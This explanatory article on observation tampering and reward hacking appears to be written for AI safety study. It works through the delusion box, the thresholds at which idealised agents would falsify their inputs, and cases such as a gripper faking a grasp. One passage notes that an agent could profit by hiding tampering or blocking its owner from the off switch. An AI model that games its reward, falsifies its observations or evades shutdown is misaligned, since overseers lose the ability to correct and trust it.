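# Observation and sensor tampering as a threat to learning about the world

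## How feedback reaches a learner and where it can be altered

Observation tampering happens when an agent's own action changes what a sensor reports without changing what the sensor is meant to measure. For example, a seller who winds back a car's odometer lowers the reading but not the distance the car has travelled. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers study the problem because a learning system receives all its information about the world, including what its designers teach it about how to behave, through channels such as cameras, log files, test results and user ratings. A system capable enough to act on the world can often act on these channels too. Traditional models of rational action leave this possibility out because, as Demski and Garrabrant observe in *Embedded Agency* (2019), they treat the agent as cleanly separate from its environment, whereas a real robot is a physical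 object in the same room as its camera.

### From the diamond to the reward

*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, uses a common example in the field, in which cameras watch a diamond in a vault. Here, a robot guards the vault and, for simplicity, a single camera points at the diamond's pedestal.

At any moment the vault is in some state: the diamond is on its pedestal or gone, the door is open or shut. The camera turns that state into an image, and the image that arrives at one step is the robot's observation. The robot combines the image with what it already believed and ends up with an updated belief about the vault. It then picks an action, such as patrolling or bolting the door, which changes the state, and the camera takes the next image. Meanwhile a small program takes the same image as its input and outputs a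 number, say 1 if a diamond is visible and 0 if not. That number is the reward. With $s_t$ for the state at step $t$, $o_t$ for the observation and $r_t$ for the reward, the chain is

$$o_t = O(s_t), \qquad r_t = R(o_t).$$

The reward depends on the diamond only through the image. Theoretical work often skips this step and writes the reward as a function of the state itself. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) objects that in the real world the reward always depends on some observation of the state, which can be corrupted.

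Several states can produce the same image. A diamond and a good glass copy look alike from two metres away, and the camera can't see behind the pedestal. Because of this partial observation, the robot has to work with probabilities. Suppose the robot is 90% confident that the diamond is in place. Glare makes a diamond in place look absent in 1 image out of 100, while a stolen diamond looks absent in 95 out of 100. An image in which the pedestal looks empty then cuts the robot's confidence to about 9% (0.9 × 0.01 weighed against 0.1 × 0.95). Real agents usually have to approximate this calculation. The probabilities come from the agent's world model, its internal representation of how the world is and how it responds to actions.

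Images can train the robot in two ways. In one, the world model predicts the next image, and training adjusts the model to lower its prediction loss, a number that grows with the error. The loss is often the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what appeared. A model that gave a 90% probability to seeing the diamond has a loss of about 0.1 if the diamond appears and about 2.3 if the pedestal is empty.

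The other way is reinforcement learning. The robot tries actions and collects rewards, and training makes the actions that led to a higher total more likely. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) separates the observed reward, which the agent receives, from the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers had in mind. The robot's observed reward is 1 whenever a diamond shows in the image, and the owner's intended reward is 1 whenever the diamond is in the vault. The two agree, apart from occasional flashes of glare, as long as the camera works and nobody brings in a copy of the diamond.

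### Two kinds of feedback through one lens

An image of an empty pedestal therefore provides two kinds of feedback. It is empirical feedback, meaning evidence that corrects beliefs, because it shows that a forecast failed. A plan that fails also provides empirical feedback, as when the robot counted on the bolt to hold and the door opened anyway. The image is also value feedback, a signal meant to correct what the agent pursues, because it results in a reward of 0. Human approval and disapproval are other forms of value feedback.

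Both kinds of feedback pass through the same camera. A photograph of the diamond taped over the lens would keep the reward at 1 and the forecasts of the next image almost perfect, because every image would show the photograph.

Value feedback can also be ambiguous, even when nobody has touched the camera. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) analyses an idealised agent that must infer its goal from its observations. Its designers send a large reward to indicate that something about the world satisfies them. The agent may conclude that sending the reward is itself what satisfied them, and no observation can rule this out, because every satisfying event it has met came with a reward. The robot in the vault faces a similar ambiguity, because its whole record of rewards fits "keep the diamond here" and "keep a diamond in the picture"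 equally well.

### Three places to interfere

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) points out that a physical device has to compute even an abstract reward, such as the score in a board game. An agent that can act broadly enough could in principle interfere with that device. In the vault, it could do so in three places.

The nearest place where feedback can be altered is the sensor. The robot can tape a photograph over the lens, or stand a glass copy on the pedestal once the thief has left. Everitt and colleagues study this kind of tampering in a small grid world, where an agent sees only four tiles at a time and earns reward for the diamonds that appear in its latest view of a goal area. One tile adds a fake diamond to the view each time the agent steps on it. The fakes stay in view wherever the agent walks, like pictures taped to part of a camera lens. The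 agent gets the highest observed reward by filling all four tiles of its view with fakes and then walking to the goal area, without having pushed any real diamonds there.

The robot can also alter the camera's signal in transit, for instance by feeding last week's footage into the cable. Majha and colleagues model tampering with the camera as a change to the function that turns states into observations, and tampering with the signal as a replacement of the observation that comes out. Either way, the robot receives the same false image. The best-known example of signal tampering is the delusion box, an imaginary device that rewrites an agent's observations before they reach it.

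The last place where feedback can be altered is the program that turns images into rewards. The robot could rewrite it to output 1 for every image, or overwrite its output. Designers often train such programs on human judgements, so the robot could also alter the rewards by influencing the people who make those judgements. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) calls this feedback tampering and lists it alongside wireheading (rewriting the program's source code) and input tampering (manipulating the program's inputs).

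| Place | What the robot does | Image the robot receives | Reward the robot receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Tapes a photograph over the lens | False | False |
| Signal | Feeds old footage into the cable | False | False |
| Reward program | Edits the program to output 1 every time | True | False |

The last row differs in that the robot loses only its value feedback. After editing its reward program, it still receives an accurate picture of the thief walking out with the diamond, so its beliefs are as good as before. Interfering with the lens or the cable puts empirical feedback at risk as well.

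### Tampering, noise and attack

Sensors also go wrong for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as noise from glare. Accidents are another cause. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a weather-reporting agent that learns the wind gauge at its station has jammed and always shows "no wind". If its designers check its answers against a different station, a capable agent stops repeating the reading and estimates the wind from its other measurements, or from how windy the place usually is. Outsiders can also tamper with sensors, as when a burglar loops the vault's video. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) includes a set of test stories about an AI with a profit target, in which a third party falsifies the evidence so that the AI appears to have missed it.

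In all these cases a robot that cares about its diamond, or about accurate forecasts, has an ordinary reason to find the fault and work around it. When the robot itself causes the false reading and earns reward by it, the pressure runs the other way: training and planning both favour whatever raises the reward, and a more capable robot will find more ways of doing it. Glare does not get worse because the robot gets smarter. (A robot that knocks the camera askew on patrol has, by the letter of the definition, tampered with its observations. The literature worries about actions that training or planning selects because of what they do to the reading.)

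It is harder than it looks to say exactly which actions count. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, give a compact test. An action $a$ is "task-focused" if it affects the next observation $o$ only by way of the next state $s'$, so that

$$P(o \mid s', a) = P(o \mid s').$$

An action fails the test if it changes the observation while the state stays fixed. But a photograph taped to the lens is part of the state. If $s'$ includes everything physical in the vault, taping the photograph to the lens passes the test, because the camera accurately shows what is in front of it.

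Everitt and colleagues deal with this by considering only the relationship between the observation and the features of the state that matter for the task. Some changes in that relationship are harmless. A robot with a camera on its head changes what the camera shows each time it turns, but this isn't tampering. On their account, an agent tampers when it pushes the relationship outside the range of variation that the designers intended. This definition classifies the photograph and the glass copy correctly. But it depends on the designers' intentions, which they may never have written down, so there will be borderline cases.

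### Whose camera it is

So far the robot and the reward program have shared one camera, so a robot that covers the lens with a photograph can no longer see a thief, the door, or anything else it needs to choose its next move. Everitt and colleagues note that a shared observation somewhat reduces the incentive to tamper for this reason, and that the restraint disappears when the agent and the reward program have separate observations.

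When people supervise a machine, they and the machine usually have separate observations. Suppose the robot has its own sensors, and the wall camera feeds a monitor where a human guard watches and presses a button to approve. The guard is the overseer, the person or process that judges the system's behaviour. If a photograph is placed over the wall camera, the robot loses no knowledge, but the guard's approval no longer depends on whether the diamond is safe. The guard's own empirical feedback has failed too, since the guard sincerely believes that the diamond is safe.

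The overseer cannot fix this just by trying harder. Friedl and colleagues call a variable latent for someone who does not observe it directly, and stress that developers cannot make their feedback depend directly on what is latent for them, so the guard can directly reward only "diamond on the monitor". The overseer may know less even with equal access to the sensors. In another of their examples, a drone streams its camera and laser range-finder data to a human operator. The operator cannot interpret the cloud of laser points, so the drone may have a far better idea of the shapes around it.

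A natural precaution is to install more instruments, such as a scale under the pedestal and an alarm on the door. Measurement tampering defeats this precaution by making several measurements of a desired outcome look good even though the outcome did not occur. Roger and colleagues give an everyday example from programming, in which a model that earns reward when its code passes a set of unit tests (short automatic checks) forces the tests to pass instead of writing code that works.

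### Reward hacking and wireheading

Observation tampering is one kind of reward hacking, which Amodei and colleagues define as any solution that formally maximises the objective but perverts the designer's intent. "Specification gaming" means much the same. In their example, an office-cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess closes its eyes, which is observation tampering. If it is instead rewarded for cleaning up messes, it makes new ones to clean, which is reward hacking without observation tampering because its sensors report every mess accurately. The guard robot could do something similar by welding the vault shut with the owner outside. The image would accurately show the diamond in place, but the owner would not be happy with the result.

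An agent can tamper with its observations without being sophisticated. Africa and Ting recall a robotic gripper from a 2017 experiment that learned to place itself between the camera and an object, so that the object appeared to be in its grasp. They list this as reward hacking, but it also fits the definition of observation tampering. The gripper learned it by trial and error, without needing to understand how cameras work.

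"Wireheading" is used less consistently. The term goes back to experiments in 1954, in which rats pressed a button to stimulate electrodes in their brains' pleasure centre and forgot to eat and sleep. Everitt and colleagues apply it to interference with the reward program or its output. *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, a forum post, reserves it for direct interference with the reward signal that enters the learning algorithm. Majha and colleagues extend it to corrupted observations, and Africa and Ting define it as tampering with the observation channel, which is close to what the forum post excludes. Saying that a system "wireheads" therefore doesn't specify whether its observations are still intact, and so whether its beliefs are at risk.

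Africa and Ting also ran a small experiment, training two language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three tasks and having each model grade its own answers. When the grade served as the reward, Llama-3.1-8B's reward on a summarising task climbed to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05; with an external reward, accuracy reached about 0.20. Part of the gap between grades and accuracy would have existed anyway. On summaries, grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they set the reward, and still by about 0.55 when they had no effect on it. The experiment also gave the models a direct way to tamper, since the grade was part of what they wrote, so it provides little evidence about whether a model would seek out a sensor to tamper with.

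A self-grade used as reward carries only value feedback, while the robot's camera also carries feedback about the world. An agent that can falsify what it sees might escape correction from real-world evidence as easily as it escapes correction from people, but it might not, because its plans still have to work in the actual vault.

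## Why reward-seeking and goal-seeking agents falsify their own inputs

Whether an agent has a reason to falsify its inputs depends on what it is built to maximise. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) examines this question for agents with no practical limits, which weigh every computable environment and plan perfectly. Nobody could build such an agent, but studying one rules out incompetence as an explanation for tampering, because it would tamper with its inputs only if that were the best way to achieve what its designers specified.

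### The idealised agent

At each step, the agent acts and the environment returns an observation. The history $h$ is the list of all actions and observations so far. The agent does not know which environment it faces. It treats each candidate as a computer program $q$ that turns actions into observations, and gives each program a prior weight $\rho(q)$, its degree of belief before any evidence. The agent discards any program that would have produced different observations from those it received. The remaining programs determine the probability $\rho(o \mid ha)$ of seeing $o$ next if the agent takes action $a$.

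Suppose the vault robot has three programs left, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The two heavier ones predict that the picture will still show the diamond after the robot bolts the door, and the lightest predicts that it will show an empty pedestal. The robot therefore gives the picture with the diamond a probability of 0.8. If the picture shows an empty pedestal, only the lightest program remains.

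The agent also needs something to aim at. A utility function $u(h)$ scores every history between 0 and 1, and a horizon function $w(t,k)$ sets how much the utility at a later step $k$ counts in a decision at step $t$. Two formulas that refer to each other then give the value of every action and every history:

$$v_t(ha) = \sum_{o} \rho(o \mid ha)\, v_t(hao), \qquad v_t(h) = w(t,|h|)\,u(h) + \max_{a} v_t(ha).$$

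Here $|h|$ is the length of the history. The value of an action is the average value of the histories it could lead to, weighted by their probabilities. The value of a history is its own weighted utility plus the value of the best action that could follow. The agent computes these values over all possible futures and takes the action with the highest value.

In these formulas, a history contains actions and observations, with no direct reference to the state of the world. So $u$ can score whether the diamond appears in the image, but it can't directly score whether the diamond is in the vault.

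Ring and Orseau define different agents by choosing different $u$ and $w$. Their reinforcement-learning agent, or reward-seeker, treats each observation as a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1 plus other information about the environment. Its utility is the latest reward. It counts every step equally up to a fixed number of steps ahead and ignores later steps.

The goal-seeking agent has a utility of 1 at the step when it reaches its goal and 0 at every other step. It can reach the goal at most once, and each step of delay halves the goal's value. A function of the observations alone, $g(o_1, \dots, o_{|h|})$, determines whether the agent has reached the goal.

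### The delusion box

Even without tampering, it is hard to write a utility function with no loopholes. Ring and Orseau give the example of a robot that is rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, and soon learns to do both by turning in circles. They think an intelligent agent is also likely to find a more direct shortcut, because in the real world it has a great deal of control over its immediate surroundings, including whatever carries its inputs.

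They represent this shortcut with the delusion box, which stands for any mechanism that lets an agent modify its inputs directly. The box sits between the agent and an inner environment, which is the part of the world the designers care about. If the inner environment outputs $o^e_t$, the agent receives

$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t),$$

where $d_t$ is a program that the box runs at step $t$. The agent writes this program itself. Each of its actions has two parts, $a_t = \langle d_t, a^e_t \rangle$, where $a^e_t$ is an ordinary action in the inner environment. At the start, $d$ is the identity function, so the agent sees exactly what the inner environment puts out.

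In the vault, $a^e_t$ might be "patrol the corridor" while $d_t$ is "replace the image with one from last week". This is signal tampering, but the box also covers the other places where the robot could interfere. The reward is part of the observation, so rewriting the reward program counts too, and the paper mentions an agent that reprograms the hardware that delivers its reward.

Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, calls a reward-seeker's use of the delusion box a precise analogy to the rats in the 1954 experiments, because the agent and the rats both raise their reward through their own actions. Agents without a reward signal have no exact counterpart to the rat's electrode, but Hibbard considers the box a natural way to extend the idea of wireheading to them.

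### When a reward-seeker uses the box

The reward-seeker needs only a very simple program that always replaces the reward with 1. Uncertainty about whether the box exists holds the agent back. Let $P$ be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward per step it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone.

If the agent tries to use the box, it earns 1 per step provided that the box exists. Suppose it earns nothing at all otherwise. Its average reward is then at least

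$$P \cdot 1 + (1-P)\cdot 0 = P.$$

If the agent ignores the box, it earns $\bar r$ when the box exists. Suppose it earns the maximum of 1 when the box does not exist. Its average reward is then at most

$$P\,\bar r + (1-P)\cdot 1 = 1 - P(1-\bar r).$$

Using the box is certainly better once $P$ exceeds $1 - P(1-\bar r)$, which rearranges to

$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

This is the argument for Statement 1 of the paper, that the reward-seeker will use the delusion box to maximise its utility. If the robot's honest work earns an average reward of 0.5, it switches to the box at the latest when it is 67% confident that the box exists. If the average is 0.9, it switches at the latest when it is 91% confident. Higher rewards for honest work therefore raise this threshold, but some level of confidence is always enough unless honest work already earns a perfect reward.

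The bound is conservative because both assumptions favour honesty. The assumption that honest work would earn a perfect reward if there were no box is especially generous, since thieves could still come. If honest work earns $\bar r$ either way, the thresholds drop to 50% and 90%. A failed attempt also need not reduce the reward to zero. If it lowers the average reward by only 0.01, an agent that earns 0.9 honestly stands to gain 0.1 if the box exists and lose 0.01 if it doesn't, so trying has the higher expected reward whenever the probability that the box exists is above about 9%.

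| Average reward from honest work | Bound in Statement 1 | Honest work pays the same without a box | A failed attempt also costs only 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 50% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 91% | 90% | 9% |

The last column may match the model better than the bound does. Each action in the model includes both an ordinary action and a program for the box, so the robot could keep patrolling while it sends the program. If sending the program has no effect when there is no box, the robot loses nothing by trying, and any probability above zero that the box exists is enough to justify the attempt.

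### Why a goal does not help

Statement 2 of the paper is that the goal-seeking agent will also use the delusion box, so replacing the reward signal with a goal does not prevent the tampering.

Suppose the diamond has ended up in the next room, and the robot's goal is to receive three images in a row that show it on its pedestal. To get there honestly, the robot needs ten actions to find the diamond, carry it back and wait for the camera. With the box, it needs only three false images. Each step of delay halves the value of the goal, so the honest route is worth at most $2^{-10}$, or 1/1,024. The false images are worth $2^{-3}$, or 1/8, if the box exists. The robot should therefore use the box once

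$$P \cdot 2^{-3} > 2^{-10}, \quad \text{that is,} \quad P > 2^{-7} \approx 0.8\%.$$

In general, if the shortest string of observations that satisfies the goal has length $|o^+|$ and the honest route takes $l$ actions, the threshold is $2^{|o^+| - l}$. Each extra action on the honest route halves the threshold. If the honest route takes only $|o^+|$ actions, the threshold is 1 and the robot has no reason to falsify its observations.

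As before, the comparison favours honesty, because it assumes that the honest route always succeeds and that a robot that tries the box will fail to reach the goal if the box doesn't exist. If the robot could spend three steps trying the box and then still fetch the diamond, trying it would be worthwhile even if the probability that the box exists were only about 0.7%.

The threshold depends heavily on the agent's impatience, though. If the goal lost 1% of its value per step instead of half, the threshold would be $0.99^7$, or about 93%, because saving seven steps would hardly matter. For a robot that could go back to honest work after a failed attempt, it would still be only about 29%. The figure of under 1% shows how strong the incentive can be when delay greatly reduces the goal's value, but it shouldn't be taken as typical of agents with goals.

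The goal is a condition on images, so the false images satisfy it completely. Ring and Orseau remark that, from the agent's perspective, it is just doing its job. The argument does not apply to an agent whose utility depends on what its world model implies about the diamond itself. The result also does not hold for every utility defined on observations. In the same paper, an agent that seeks correct predictions uses the box, but one that seeks knowledge does not consistently do so.

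### AIXI and the earlier form of the argument

The best-known agent of this kind is AIXI, designed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. His *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007) begins with the point that decision theory already determines how a rational agent should act in an uncertain world if the agent knows the true prior probabilities. AIXI replaces the unknown true prior with one that favours simple models of the world. A model written as a program of $|q|$ bits gets the weight $2^{-|q|}$, so ten extra bits cut its weight by a factor of 1,024. AIXI then picks the actions with the highest expected reward, which would take infinite computing power. Yudkowsky (2015) compares it to the perfect rolling sphere of physics, an unrealistic case to understand before harder ones.

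AIXI is a reward-seeker with one particular prior, so Statement 1 applies to it. Hibbard (2012) points out in *Model-based Utility Functions* that the argument works for any prior $\rho$. It also holds if the agent replaces all its programs with the single most probable one. The result therefore does not depend on whether simplicity is the right guide to the world.

Yudkowsky made a version of the argument before Ring and Orseau. According to LessWrong's wiki entry *Delusion Box*, he argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, and so would not do what its users were trying to train it to do. The entry cites a post to the SL4 mailing list, apparently from January 2005. Ring and Orseau added the explicit thresholds and extended the argument to agents that receive no reward.

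Dewey argued in 2011, in work that Hibbard discusses, that reinforcement learners would alter their environments to get rewards, whether or not they achieved their designers' goals. Everitt and Hutter (2016) similarly write that reinforcement learning agents have an incentive to shortcut the reward sensor, and they propose a different learning scheme for that reason.

### What the arguments take for granted

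The conclusion is widely accepted, but the support for it is informal. Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" with "arguments" rather than theorems with proofs. Hibbard observes that the arguments look formal but are not complete proofs.

Much of what the argument leaves out concerns how the agent learns about the box. The agent does not know at first that its actions have two parts. A footnote adds the assumption that the agent has explored its environment and that its probability for the box has become high enough for the argument to work. But exploring can reduce reward, and an agent that maximises reward explores only when it expects this to increase its total reward.

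In the same paper, Ring and Orseau adapt a technique from Orseau's earlier work on AIXI to argue that an agent can permanently give up an action. Once the agent is confident enough that the action is harmful, it never tries it again, so it never learns whether the action has become harmless. The robot could miss the box in the same way. If it once knocked the camera loose and lost an hour of reward, it might leave the cable alone forever, and its probability for the box would stay below the threshold.

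The paper also considers a version of each agent that already knows its true environment. For such a reward-seeker, $P$ is 1 whenever there is a box, so the box is worth using if the honest reward is below 1. The paper predicts, but does not prove, that the learning agents will approach this behaviour over time. The argument therefore shows only that an agent will use the box if it becomes confident enough that there is one. More capable agents are more likely to become that confident, since an agent with a good world model can work out how a camera cable behaves without pulling on it first.

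The model also shields the agent from the consequences of tampering. Nobody in the inner environment can read the program in the box and respond to it. The agents are also immortal in this part of the paper, though not in a later part, and the paper acknowledges that they therefore have nothing to lose by using the box. A real robot has an owner who could switch it off. Suppose the robot looks a hundred steps ahead and the owner would switch it off ten steps after it started tampering. Tampering would earn a total reward of 10, while honest work at an average of 0.5 per step would earn 50. A reward-seeker would then stay honest unless it could hide the tampering or stop the owner from reaching the switch.

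### Whether trained systems pursue reward

Statement 1 applies to an agent whose utility is defined as its reward. Developers who train a neural network with reinforcement learning don't write that definition into the network. They choose a reward and a training algorithm, and the trained network may or may not pursue that reward.

In the simplest policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, the network takes an observation $o$ and gives a probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid o)$ to each action, where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. After the network has acted and a reward $r$ has arrived, the algorithm changes the parameters by

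$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o),$$

where $\alpha$ is a small constant. This makes the chosen action more likely in similar circumstances, and the larger the reward, the larger the change. The reward sets the size of the adjustment. The network need not receive it as an input or contain any prediction of it.

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) objects that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, so the trained system does not necessarily value reward for its own sake. The essay uses the term "reward optimizer" only for an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. For example, such an agent would choose the reward for eating pizza over the pizza itself.

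In the vault, the test would offer the robot a choice between a stolen diamond with a photograph over the lens and a safe diamond with the camera unplugged. A reward-seeker in Ring and Orseau's sense would choose the photograph. A trained robot might have picked up habits, such as bolting doors and chasing intruders, that would lead it to protect the diamond.

The objection is limited in scope because the essay, as Turner says in a 2023 note, addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly without learning a model of the environment to plan with. A system that searches its world model for the plan with the highest predicted reward does have reward as its objective. It roughly approximates the agent in Statement 1, and the objection gives no reason to expect it to leave the box alone.

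Even where the objection holds, training can still select for tampering. The update rule does not distinguish a reward for a real diamond from a reward for a photograph of one. If the robot happens to block the lens with a photograph and receives a reward of 1, the algorithm makes that action more likely next time. The robotic gripper that only appeared to grasp its object learned to do so in this way, and it need not have valued reward. The forum essay *two notions of a goal* separates what training optimises from what the trained agent's own actions optimise, and either kind of optimisation can lead to tampering.

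Learning to tamper through training depends on luck, because a policy-gradient method can only strengthen actions that the system has taken. If an untrained robot would cover the lens in one run out of a million, and training lasts for ten thousand runs, there is a 99% chance that it never does so during training. A planner with an accurate world model could cover the lens on its first day.

Language models narrow this difference. Before reinforcement learning begins, they learn from text, some of which describes rewards and how systems have gamed them. A model may therefore already do some reasoning about how to obtain reward, which training can then reinforce. It is hard to establish whether this produces systems that value reward itself, because a model that mentions reward in its reasoning may only be using the word as shorthand for doing well.

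A robot that pursues reward and a robot with only a trained habit of tampering can both cover the lens and collect the same reward, so the training record can't be used to tell them apart. The difference shows when circumstances change. If the owner puts a guard beside the lens, the reward-seeking robot looks for another way to get reward and may tamper with the cable instead, while the robot with the habit might keep reaching for the lens even after this stops earning reward.

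## How agents that seek predictions or knowledge treat their observations

A reward-seeking agent falsifies its observations because false ones can bring as much reward as true ones. Ring and Orseau argue that an agent seeking correct predictions also uses the delusion box to falsify its observations, even though its score depends on being right, while an agent seeking knowledge mostly avoids the box.

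### An agent that wants to be right

The prediction-seeking agent has a utility of 1 at each step where it correctly predicts its next observation and 0 at every other step. Its horizon function is the same as the reward-seeker's. Its prediction is whichever observation it considers most probable:

$$\hat o_t = \arg\max_{o}\, \rho(o \mid h).$$

This agent makes errors as it learns. Suppose a camera reports only "diamond" or "no diamond". The agent predicts whichever report the programs with more total weight predict, so each error rules out programs that held at least half of the remaining weight. The true program $q$ is never ruled out, so the agent makes at most about $-\log_2 \rho(q)$ errors, where $\rho(q)$ is the prior weight of $q$. If that weight is 1/1,024, the limit is about 10.

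Statement 3 of the paper is that this agent will use the delusion box. The argument for this is that the agent can learn that there is a box more easily than it can learn to predict the real vault. To predict the vault, it has to find the one program that describes the vault in full, including the thieves' habits. To use the box, it only has to become confident that there is one, and many different programs include a box. Suppose the programs with a box have a combined prior weight of 1/1,024, and the true program has a weight of $2^{-1000}$. The agent would then become confident that there is a box after about 10 errors, but could make 1,000 before it learned the vault.

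Once programs with a box hold more than half of the remaining weight, the agent tells the box to output something predictable, such as the same picture of the diamond at every step. Every later prediction is correct, but the true images no longer reach the agent, so it knows almost nothing about the vault except that it contains a box.

The box gains the agent only as many correct predictions as it would have gotten wrong by watching the vault honestly. In the paper's model, the environment is a deterministic program, so the agent eventually stops making errors, and one that had already learned the vault completely would gain nothing from the box. Real cameras, however, are noisy. If glare unpredictably spoils 1 image in 100, a robot that knows everything else about the vault still gets 1 prediction in 100 wrong, so the box would always slightly improve its accuracy.

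An agent could also make its observations predictable without a box. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), Orseau said that an agent wanting to predict all its possible futures might jump into a trap where it would observe the same thing whatever it did. Its predictions would then be perfect.

### The dark room

One influential family of theories of the brain faces a similar difficulty. These theories hold that organisms perceive and act to minimise surprise, roughly the error in their predictions of what they will sense. Critics object that such an organism should find a dark, unchanging room and stay there, which animals don't do. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this objection as a conversation between its three authors: a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher.

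The standard reply is that surprise depends on what the organism expects. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes the unpredictability of sensory states as such, $H[S]$, from their surprise given a particular model, $H[S \mid m]$. Evolution and experience supply the model with expectations, such as that the body will not run short of water or sugar. Most animals would find a long stay in a dark room very surprising. If an animal's model gives darkness a probability of 5% at any moment, each dark moment has a surprise of $-\ln 0.05$, or about 3, compared with about 0.05 for each light moment.

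This only works if the animal keeps its expectation despite experience. An animal that learned only from what it saw would come to expect darkness after a month in the dark, and the room would stop being surprising. Some expectations therefore have to resist revision, and an expectation that an animal acts to fulfil rather than revise is hard to distinguish from a preference. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* calls these expectations "prior preferences" and says they solve the dark-room problem. It adds that a bat might expect to spend long periods in the dark.

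A review of the book *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who concludes from the dark room that perception and action can't be only about reducing surprise. The reviewer thinks this misunderstands the theory, because surprise is always relative to a model. But if the model contains the animal's preferences, the two positions are closer than they sound. *Controlled optimism* (Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, 2020) continued the dispute by replying to a new statement of the problem by Sun and Firestone.

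The reply does not protect an agent against a delusion box, even if it works for animals. An agent that expects to see light and food can have the box show it both. Its fixed expectations only limit which images it will accept, whereas Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent has no fixed expectations and will accept any constant image.

### An agent that wants to rule things out

The knowledge-seeking agent has the utility function

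$$u(h) = -\rho(h),$$

where $\rho(h)$ is the combined prior weight of all the programs that fit the history so far. The more programs the agent has ruled out, the higher its utility. Its horizon function counts only one step, a fixed distance ahead, so it plans for how much it will know by then and doesn't care in what order it finds things out.

Take the robot with three programs left, weighing 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and suppose that it can look behind the pedestal, where each program predicts a different picture. Whichever picture appears, one program survives. The expected remaining weight is

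$$0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.38.$$

If the robot looks at the front of the pedestal instead, the two heavier programs predict the same picture, and the expected remaining weight is $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. If all three programs contain a box and the robot orders last week's footage, they all predict it, so the remaining weight is 1 and the robot learns nothing. The robot therefore looks behind the pedestal, where the expected remaining weight is lowest.

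Statement 4 generalises this to show that the knowledge-seeker will not consistently use the delusion box. However long it watches images that it ordered itself, it can't rule out any of the programs that contain a box, so $\rho(h)$ never falls below their combined weight. In the earlier example, the box could lower $\rho(h)$ only to 1/1,024, while true images from the vault can lower it much further, towards $2^{-1000}$, the weight of the single true program. As Orseau explained the intuition to Muehlhauser, an agent can't fake knowledge by manipulating its environment, because it already knows what it would be putting there.

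A good knowledge-seeker may well tamper once or twice, though not consistently, because a robot that isn't sure whether there is a box learns something by trying it. The agent protects the information in its observations, even if the images are false. If the box turned every image into its photographic negative, the robot could recover everything from the negatives and would have no reason to prefer the originals.

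Ring and Orseau's argument for Statement 4 covers only the optimal variant, which already knows its true environment. The agent's utility still measures what a learner starting from $\rho$ would have ruled out, so it knows in advance where the informative observations are. In their discussion, they say the learning agent also avoids using the box constantly, but they give no proof.

A follow-up paper, *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011), proves that in deterministic environments, and for a class of horizon functions, a learning knowledge-seeker is strongly asymptotically optimal, which means that its expected utility eventually matches the best achievable from its current situation. The result doesn't limit how badly the agent does before then. *AIXIjs* (Aslanides, 2017), which presents a software demonstration of these agents, warns that once an agent has fallen into a trap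 with no exit, every policy counts as asymptotically optimal, because no policy could do better from there. A robot that destroyed its only camera in its first week might therefore still count as asymptotically optimal.

### When the box can produce noise

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) attaches two conditions to Statement 4. A knowledge-seeker may prefer the environment to the box if the box's programs can't generate all observations at random with equal probability, and if the agent can't already predict the environment. The argument fails if the box has a source of randomness. Suppose the box can show any of 1,024 pictures, all equally likely. Each picture then cuts $\rho(h)$ by a factor of 1,024, just as if the robot had ruled out more than 99.9% of the possibilities. A look at a real vault would rarely cut $\rho(h)$ by that much.

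Orseau acknowledged the same weakness to Muehlhauser. He said the 2011 agent may mistake noise for information and watch television static forever, and he thought one could well call this self-delusion.

An ordinary random-number program wouldn't fool the idealised agent, since it can calculate the output of any program it wrote. An agent with limited computing power might find the output as unpredictable as real noise, so the loophole is wider for practical systems than Hibbard's condition suggests.

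*Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) closes the loophole for an idealised agent by changing what counts as knowledge. The agent's candidate environments may now be random, so each environment $\nu$ gives a probability to every observation instead of predicting exactly one. The agent has a degree of belief $w_\nu$ in each environment. The entropy of these beliefs, $\mathrm{Ent}(w) = -\sum_\nu w_\nu \log_2 w_\nu$, measures how spread out they are, and is 0 when the agent is certain which environment it is in. The utility of an observation is the information gained, which is the entropy of the beliefs before the observation minus their entropy after it.

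As Aslanides shows step by step, the gain that the agent expects from an action is

$$\sum_\nu w_\nu\, \mathrm{KL}(\nu \,\|\, \xi), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\nu \,\|\, \xi) = \sum_o \nu(o) \log_2 \frac{\nu(o)}{\xi(o)}.$$

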